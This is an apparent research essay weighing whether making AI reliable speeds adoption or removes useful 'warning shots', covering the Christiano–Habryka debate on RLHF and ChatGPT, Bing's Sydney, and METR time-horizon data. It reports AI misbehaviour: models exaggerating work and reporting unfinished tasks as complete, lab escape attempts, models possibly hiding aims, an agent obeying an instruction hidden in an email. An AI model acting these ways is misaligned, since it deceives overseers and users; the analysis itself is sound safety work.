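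Supporters of commercial safety work can answer that some buyers care about hidden failures. A defence ministry can't judge a system by its clean record in peacetime, so it has reason to pay for evidence of what the model is doing internally. The American plan proposes to fund interpretability for roughly this reason. Anthropic's information sheet for business customers describes its research on deception and warns that advanced systems might learn to hide their capabilities or intentions and mislead their operators. The company is thus advertising research on the danger that proponents of the acceleration argument fear most. If businesses will pay for protection against models that deceive them, their spending also helps protect everyone else to some extent.

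This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because buyers can't easily tell whether they are getting safety or only reassurance. The UK government admits that the quality of services on its assurance market is unclear, and cites a report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The firms being assessed may also refuse to share the information that assessors need. For the most powerful systems, assessors may have no adequate service to offer. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the government's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

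Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group critical of the industry, criticizes the company for focusing too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. If so, at least one commercial developer has worked on dangers that its customers couldn't see. But she also says that the company is now dropping the "veneer of safety" it used to market itself. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thinks the same filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

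Ralston accepts that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, which he says include existential threats from misaligned systems. He thinks these need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. The remaining disagreement is about whether selling reliability builds skills and tools for that research or draws people away from it. Apart hopes it will build them, but warns founders that their research will probably drift towards less useful work unless their financial incentives match their safety aims.

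## The view that unreliable AI slows adoption and gives useful warnings

People who see some value in unreliable AI are usually thinking of one of two benefits, slower adoption or useful warnings, though they often don't distinguish between them. The firm got both when its IT department hid an instruction in a test email and the AI agent obeyed it. The firm kept a clerk between the agent and the bank account, and it learned, without suffering harm, that a stranger's email could control its software.

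One argument for this view is that errors keep AI out of high-stakes roles, which gives researchers and governments more time to prepare for stronger systems. Another is that people learn about a danger from small, visible failures, often called "warning shots", before large failures become possible. On this argument, developers who patch the symptoms hide the underlying problem.

Slowing adoption and providing warnings partly conflict. If nobody trusts an AI agent with payments, it can't cause a memorable theft, so the more unreliability slows adoption, the fewer warnings it produces. Both effects can occur together only if AI fails visibly in minor jobs and people draw conclusions from those failures about major ones.

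### Errors as a brake

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* gives the clearest version of the argument that unreliable AI slows adoption. In it, Wei Dai argues against working on the safety problems that leaders can already see. A comment on Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, applies this argument to alignment work at AI companies, which the commenter thinks is "almost by definition" work on visible problems. The commenter would make exceptions only for people who can explain why their work is different or still worthwhile. But Dai's advice is about where researchers should spend their time, and it is hard to find anyone who asks companies to leave known faults in place.

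More people hold the weaker view that fixing faults has a downside. The AI safety company Conjecture defends a general form of this view in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture calls speeding up public progress towards human-level AI "obviously bad" for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but accepts that it may sometimes be necessary. Because money and prestige already encourage people to find arguments for advancing AI, Conjecture wants the case for each exception to be overwhelming.

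Conjecture was replying partly to Paul Christiano, who had argued that holding back RLHF would only postpone the effect. People would underestimate AI for longer, and change would be more abrupt once they realized what it could do. The same could happen with reliability. If thousands of firms don't let AI handle their payments because of hidden instructions, and someone then finds a defense, they might all start doing so in the same year.

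Conjecture answers that revealing what existing models can do also advances AI. For a few years, only a small group around the game AI Dungeon knew that models did better when told to reason in steps. Once the trick became public, developers trained models to use it. Conjecture concludes that the delay in publicizing it slowed progress drastically, and that even a small early gain has large effects later because progress is exponential.

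That last point is weaker than it sounds. If AI capabilities double every year, a one-off 10% gain brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether the gain comes now or in five years. The effect grows only if the gain also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment.

Some of the best evidence that unreliability slows AI adoption comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who don't want it slowed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because testers can't anticipate everything a complex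 model will encounter in use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely expand their road tests faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, since "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

They predict this effect but do not recommend leaving AI unreliable. They want governments to help AI spread through training, open data and clearer laws, and they welcome research that makes accidents less likely. They regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, so they aren't trying to slow AI down to gain time to prevent it. Someone who fears that catastrophe can't simply rely on their forecast, because it assumes that AI will behave much like earlier technologies.

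One of their own examples shows that errors slow adoption only if buyers discover them before adopting the tool. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. But one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

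Competition may also push unreliable systems into use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safer self-driving car companies did better commercially. Waymo deployed cautiously and did well, while Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. They acknowledge that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to the algorithm that chose what someone saw. When an AI agent wires money to a fraudster, the victim and the cause are obvious, as in a car crash. Harm from an agent that slightly skews thousands of credit decisions is harder to trace, as with social media, so such failures probably do less to slow adoption.

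### Failures as warnings

The warning argument also has supporters, though critics often report their views for them. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) writes that people apparently on her own side keep telling her "we just have to hope for warning shots". In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the head of an AI company told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell explains in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the executive didn't expect governments to act until such a disaster happened. That view is pessimistic about governments, but it isn't advice to leave AI unsafe.

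The claim that patches hide problems has a longer history. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, Scott Alexander warned on his blog Astral Codex Ten that thoughtless RLHF would "just push the bot in a circle around these failure modes". If trainers punish unhelpful answers, for example, the model may give more false ones.

Ryan Greenblatt describes a subtler mechanism in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He gave long, difficult tasks to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They often exaggerated what they had done, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. But when he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered right away that they hadn't. Greenblatt thinks training had rewarded them for appearing to succeed.

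He expected companies to fix what customers notice. He gave a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be much rarer on tasks like his, or at least no longer a leading obstacle to using the models. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks that even experts struggle to check. Companies prefer training methods that produce models that behave well in use. Such methods can favour a model that cheats during training but not in front of customers. They would also fail to screen out a model that hid its aims to gain power later.

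A symptom could plausibly disappear this way while its cause remains, although Greenblatt's evidence is mainly his own experience with demanding tasks. He still wants companies to address the fault, because he thinks it already makes AI worse at safety research, where results are often hard to check.

An obvious objection to welcoming failures is that they hurt people now. Elmore says she "will never hope for a disaster", because she is trying to prevent them. Patients whose condition a faulty tool misses never agreed to be used as a warning. A supporter of the warning argument can reply that a small disaster is better than a large one, but this justifies leaving a fault in place only if the small disaster would prevent the large one and nothing less harmful would.

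A test let the firm learn about hidden instructions without losing any money, but people find harmless demonstrations easier to dismiss. AI models have tried to escape their servers in laboratory tests. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the response as "more or less, a collective shrug". The models tried only some of the time, in contrived situations, and may have been playing a role.

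### What makes a failure informative

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), which supports an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, sets out eight conditions for a failure to produce an effective response:

- It is likely to happen at all.
- It comes early enough for people to act.
- It makes a strong impression.
- It happens suddenly.
- It surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
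- People blame AI for it, whether or not they are right.
- It turns them against further AI development.
- Someone has a suitable policy ready.

Severity alone doesn't make an incident an effective warning. The post compares two cyberattacks that didn't involve AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in.

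A disaster involving AI also might not be traced to AI or cause a backlash against it. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI had helped, and governments would probably want more AI to fight the disease. After a cyberattack, defenders may also want better AI. The post concludes that there may well be no failure that leads to an adequate response, and that governments shouldn't wait for one.

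People can draw the wrong lesson even from a failure that meets all eight conditions. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the firm learns to guard against hidden instructions but learns little about a system that conceals its aims. The best reply is that some precautions, such as limiting what an agent can access and reporting incidents, help in both cases. Some failures also resemble the larger danger more closely than others. When a model misreads a 3 as an 8, people learn almost nothing about deception, so fixing the error removes little useful warning. They learn more when a model reports unfinished work as complete. Training a model to stop exaggerating could therefore remove a more useful warning, if the training removes the visible behaviour without its cause.

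Timing may be harder to get right. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* includes the objection that very few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to take over. One reply is that more systems would qualify if a failure only had to kill many people or scare those who hear of it. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* (2026) considers useful warnings more likely than early safety arguments assumed, partly because AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system might attempt something harmful and fail. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a high bar by requiring that more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development before a point of no return, which people might pass without noticing.

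People may also get used to failure. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* calls this "frog boiling" and cites drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* explains that its author used to assume a warning would alert politicians to the danger, but now doubts that societies can still recognize one. If these sources are right, frequent minor AI errors could leave people less alert to a serious one. The warning argument therefore gives no general reason to prefer more errors.

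### The false-security objection

In his exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks objected more broadly that people who look for any harmful side effect may end up cutting useful safety work because it could create a "false sense of security". He said that safety engineering rejects this policy in every industry; carmakers, for example, don't leave out seat belts for fear that drivers will feel too safe.

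A defender of the warning argument can reply that a crash test is evidence only about the model of car that crashed, whereas fixing today's AI can create misplaced confidence in later systems. That is a good reason to say clearly what a fix doesn't cover and to test for the underlying cause, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fix.

Christiano doubted that withholding RLHF would help. If RLHF can remove a problem, companies will use it when the problem appears, or find a cruder patch. He thought it "unreasonably optimistic" to expect superficial problems to force people into deep solutions. Researchers can also keep training some models without the fix to study the fault. This preserves the evidence for specialists, but probably not for the public, which tends to ignore laboratory results.

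### What the warning argument predicts

The warning argument makes claims about how people and models behave, so events such as the AI incidents of 2026 can count for or against it. If it is right, several things should happen:

1. After a striking failure that people blame on AI, firms and governments restrict similar systems as well as the one that failed. If they fix the single fault and carry on, they have learned much less than the argument needs.
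2. The restrictions last after the news coverage ends, and apply to more capable models.
3. People respond by slowing AI down more than by buying extra AI for protection.
4. Repeated failures make people more cautious. If each one gets a smaller reaction than the last, people are becoming used to them.
5. Governments that have seen minor failures spend more on dangers that those failures don't directly reveal, such as hidden aims.
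6. As AI makes fewer visible errors, concern about catastrophe falls. If concern rises while errors become rarer, then visible errors are not its main source.
7. Faults that developers have removed from ordinary tasks persist on tasks that people can't easily check.

The case for leaving a fault visible holds only if patches hide the causes of failures and people respond to the failures they see. Suppose a patched system still has faults on hard-to-check tasks, but nobody would have changed course after a visible failure. Patching then conceals a real problem, but leaving the fault in place would only have added to the harm.

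## Whether training on human feedback made ChatGPT possible

RLHF is the best-documented case of alignment research that may have made a commercial product possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months Google and Microsoft were racing to build rivals or add chatbots to their own products. Whether RLHF was responsible depends largely on how well ChatGPT would have done with simpler training.

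### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly on web pages. If someone then asks it to write an email querying an invoice, it may respond with a similar request, because web pages often list writing exercises together. The model may be able to write the email, but it hasn't been trained to treat the request as an instruction.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors providing the feedback. The training had four steps:

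1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step on its own is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produced several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and contractors ranked them from best to worst.
3. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score.
4. The first model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

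The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead for A means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the model also loses points for drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the contractors. Without that penalty, it could learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly but no person would like.

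### What InstructGPT achieved

InstructGPT is several generations old, but its results show what training on human feedback added at the time. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

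InstructGPT also made fewer false statements. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of questions that many people get wrong, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the model that had only imitated the contractors' answers made things up on the first kind of task even less often than the finished InstructGPT.

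Training on human feedback had obvious commercial appeal early on. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a reaction written soon after the release, recommends the work even to people who care only about capabilities, because it gave equal performance with about a hundredth of the parameters. "Equal performance" overstates the result, since raters were judging how well the models answered customers' requests. They can prefer a small model that follows instructions to a large one that ignores the question, even if the small model is no better at hard problems.

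These results don't settle what reinforcement learning added to supervised training. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that it mattered a lot, and cites raters' preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter model over GPT-3. He mistakenly describes that GPT-3 as having had supervised fine-tuning, when it had no training on the contractors' data. In the 2022 paper's direct comparison, raters preferred models with reinforcement learning to supervised models of the same size, but the gain was smaller than the gain over the original GPT-3.

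### Habryka and Christiano on ChatGPT

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and developers could fix obvious problems with cruder tricks. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

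Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, replied that he was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said he had been telling people for two years that RLHF was pushing on "commercialization bottlenecks". He recalled Christiano and others doubting this, arguing that if RLHF were so valuable, commercial researchers would already be working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering, but if his memory is right, he predicted the commercial effect before it happened, which supports his view.

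Christiano had a different explanation for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas earlier models were mainly for software developers, and it was easy to try. People also hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3, so the chatbot surprised them. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning on good dialogues.

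He was right that RLHF wasn't the only difference. The model underneath ChatGPT was stronger than GPT-3, and OpenAI had already built much of the product for another purpose. Ngo says ChatGPT inherited a lot of its code from WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already used a question-and-answer format and RLHF. Its leader, John Schulman, had presented it partly as alignment work, on the theory that a model that could look things up would be more honest. So even if RLHF mattered less than Habryka thought, research done partly for alignment still contributed to ChatGPT through WebGPT.

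The closest thing to a direct test of RLHF is a comparison between two models that OpenAI sold to developers. To make text-davinci-002, OpenAI had people rate a model's answers and then trained the model to imitate the best ones. For text-davinci-003, it used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. One commenter who had tried conversing with text-davinci-002 found the conversations unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better from the first day. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

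OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released 003 only a few days before ChatGPT, so the public got reinforcement learning and the free chat interface at almost the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. If 003 had been on sale for a year without attracting much attention, that would have been good evidence that the interface mattered more.

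An average quality score may also miss the worst answers, which matter most to a company with a reputation to protect. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent terrible ones. The pseudonymous writer Gwern similarly argued that a small difference on ordinary test questions is weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave once thousands of people try to make it misbehave. If so, supervised training might produce a chatbot that is almost as useful as one trained with RLHF but much less robust. Habryka thought previous chatbots had failed mainly because they said controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over this. Christiano thought they had failed mainly because the underlying models were much weaker.

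"Without RLHF" is also somewhat ambiguous. The method behind 002 relies on human ratings too, and some researchers count it as a form of RLHF. If people had picked out the good dialogues in Christiano's alternative, it would be a simpler way of training on human feedback. His argument would then show that ChatGPT could have been built without a reward model and reinforcement learning, but not that it could have been built without people judging its answers.

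### Turning $10 billion into weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT was only one of many influences on investment, along with GPT-3, better chips and the decisions of Google's leaders. If each received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he argued, the total would far exceed the variation in investment to be explained.

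Habryka answered with a rough calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending. He guessed that this total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of that variation depended on which products took off. By these estimates, product success accounted for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. This share seemed modest to him for the most successful AI product so far.

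Christiano then accepted that $10 billion, an increase of 2–5% on $200–500 billion, might be reasonable. He also corrected his own objection, noting that if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent factors could each move it by $10 billion, since they would often cancel out.

He guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring human-level AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He didn't spell out the calculation, but a simple one gives similar figures. If investment doubles every two years, a lasting 2% increase makes spending reach each later level about three weeks early, and a 5% increase about seven weeks early. If a third of AI progress comes from extra spending and the rest would have happened on schedule, powerful AI arrives one to two and a half weeks sooner. The effect would be smaller if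 spending grew faster, and larger if spending accounted for more of the progress.

Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release, including its effects beyond investment, sped up progress towards human-level AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards human-level AI than most AI investment does, so each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks for investment alone by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, which raised his average further.

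| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | Accepts about $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar | No adjustment | 3–5 times that of average AI investment |
| Acceleration from the whole release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small, since supervised training would have done nearly as well | At least half |

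The last row matters most for judging alignment research. By Habryka's figures, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks, while by Christiano's it could be a few days or less. They disagreed more about how much of ChatGPT's effect to attribute to RLHF than about the size of that effect.

Both men were guessing before the investment had happened. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. Spending on AI has since grown far beyond the totals they had in mind, so $10 billion now looks small in absolute terms, but much of that growth might have happened without ChatGPT.

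Christiano expected that, even without ChatGPT, people would soon have realised what language models could do, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have set off the same rush, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by at most 15 weeks, and powerful AI by less, because some progress didn't depend on the rush. The upper half of Habryka's range would then be hard to defend.

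This reply is weaker if Christiano was right that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use. In that case, GPT-4 might not have had the same effect had OpenAI offered it only to developers. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was working on adding OpenAI's technology to Bing before ChatGPT came out, and that some Microsoft employees worried ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing. So the public would probably have had a powerful chatbot within a few months anyway, although the one Microsoft released made a rather different impression from ChatGPT.

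### Sydney as a natural experiment

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, argued with users and insulted them, especially in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to a few turns.

Habryka saw this as new evidence. He believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the best available alternative to RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". If he was right, a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

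Habryka was relying on Gwern, who had proposed in a comment on *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues. Gwern later added that this "has now been confirmed". Microsoft did confirm that Bing ran on GPT-4, but the evidence that Sydney had no RLHF is good but less direct. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a version of GPT-4 that needed more training. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, wrote that a new set of chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern plausibly took this to mean that the earlier version had been fine-tuned without RLHF, though Parakhin didn't say so outright.

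Even if Gwern is right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways:

- It used a stronger underlying model.
- It read web pages while answering, so users could publish text designed to influence it.
- It sometimes lost track of who had said what in a long conversation. Parakhin said that it would then continue an argument by predicting what the user might say next.
- Microsoft had been in a hurry and, by Parakhin's account, had concentrated on other problems.

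One commenter added that Sydney repeated itself much more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which was trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Habryka agreed that poor data might be the cause, but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave far worse failures than ChatGPT's. Sydney is therefore reasonable evidence that a rushed chatbot without RLHF can go badly wrong, but much weaker evidence about the careful supervised training that Christiano had in mind.

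"Economically unviable" also seems too strong. Microsoft kept the chatbot running, and Parakhin was soon discussing how far to relax the limits. His March comment fits Habryka's prediction that Microsoft would turn to RLHF, but it doesn't show that RLHF was the only fix that would have worked.

Sydney's release also suggests that unreliability does not always hold back deployment. Microsoft released the chatbot even though OpenAI had warned that it might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Its faults later limited what people could do with it. Better training might therefore have led people to use Sydney more without making Microsoft release it sooner.

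### Whether others would have developed RLHF anyway

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He pointed to Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without any earlier alignment work.

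Habryka didn't find this convincing, because Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Better evidence would be a company that developed RLHF without any connection to Christiano's circle, but the early examples had such connections. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who led work on DeepMind's RLHF-trained chatbot Sparrow, had earlier started the OpenAI team that first applied the method to language models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but later concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

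His surprise supports Habryka, since it suggests that a leading company might not have tried RLHF so soon on its own. But it doesn't show that companies would have ignored the idea for long. Once chatbots were close to profitable, companies would have had a strong reason to try every way of improving them.

One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued, then his work on it did no good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a better way, still matters. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. It leaves open whether having RLHF a few years early helped safety research more than it sped up the rest of AI development.

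Christiano wanted RLHF to be a foundation for harder methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work too complex to check alone. He admitted that most of this follow-up research hadn't worked well on models as weak as GPT-3, so researchers could have worked on something else until companies developed RLHF. He considered this the best argument that his work had achieved little. Ngo is harsher, writing that the next step "never came" and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI.

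Christiano thought there was a stronger case against safety-minded researchers helping to train large language models. Ngo reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, justified building GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by arguing that alignment research needed models strong enough to discuss human values. Irving recalled that when his team struggled to make models follow instructions, they decided to "just make the language models stronger". By Ngo's account, Christiano opposed this internally. If wanting to do RLHF helped justify GPT-3, it may have sped up AI years before ChatGPT. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for the release don't include that effect.

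## Why small error rates rule out long unattended tasks

ChatGPT users can read each answer before acting on it, but an agent working alone may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work, and one bad step can spoil the whole task.

### How errors compound

Suppose the firm wants its agent to close the books each month, which takes 100 steps such as matching a payment to an invoice or converting a foreign currency amount. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent that gets each step right with probability p gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes all 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time.

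| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the share of 100-step tasks the agent gets right. Research that removes a few remaining errors could therefore open up many new uses even if it barely raises test scores.

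### Ord's constant-hazard model

Steps vary in size, so it is often easier to measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of this human time. Under this assumption, called a constant hazard, the agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T50, its chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T50).

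The task length an agent can handle at success rate p is then T50 × log₂(1/p). This is about a third of T50 for 80% success, a seventh for 90%, and a seventieth for 99%. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of under nine minutes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures T50 and calls it the 50% time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long the tasks take people. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks in human time, and agents typically finish them several times faster than people.

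METR's August 2025 results for OpenAI's GPT-5 can be used to check Ord's model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's constant-hazard model would predict 44 minutes at 80%, so GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than the model implies. Extending METR's type of curve through the two reported points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, compared with two minutes on Ord's model. Both 99% figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the number that matters most for high-stakes unattended work, because measuring it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

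Horizons have since grown a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

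It has become harder to measure how long a task AI models can complete. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks that January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 that took more than eight hours. It later warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

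METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon. If they do, and Ord's ratio holds, the horizon must grow seventyfold, or double about six times, for agents to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, possibly less since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. At these rates, agents would reach 99% success on a task two to three and a half years after first reaching 50%. For people who value unreliability because it slows deployment, this is a rough estimate of how long it would delay the riskiest uses of each new ability.

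### Where independence fails

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but Ord's model treats them as equally hard. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate therefore came largely from combining tasks it could do with tasks it couldn't. A customer who can tell which tasks the agent always gets right can hand those over without waiting for the average to improve.

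Length can also be a poor guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

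The most important exception to independence is that agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If the firm's agent makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes the monthly accounts correctly 90% of the time instead of 37%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Repair is easiest when a mistake is obvious, as when a program fails to run, and much harder once a payment has gone to the wrong account.

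People can split long projects into parts and fix errors along the way. Suppose the firm divides the 100 steps into ten blocks of ten, checks each block, and has the agent redo any block that fails. The agent gets a block right on the first try 90% of the time. If the check catches every bad block and the second try is independent of the first, the agent gets a block right within two tries 99% of the time, and all ten blocks right 91% of the time. Cotra argues that longer projects are easier to divide, since most projects lasting many months consist of smaller ones. She doubts that dividing them will work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project and planning the division can take months. Retrying also doesn't help with a block that the agent fails every time.

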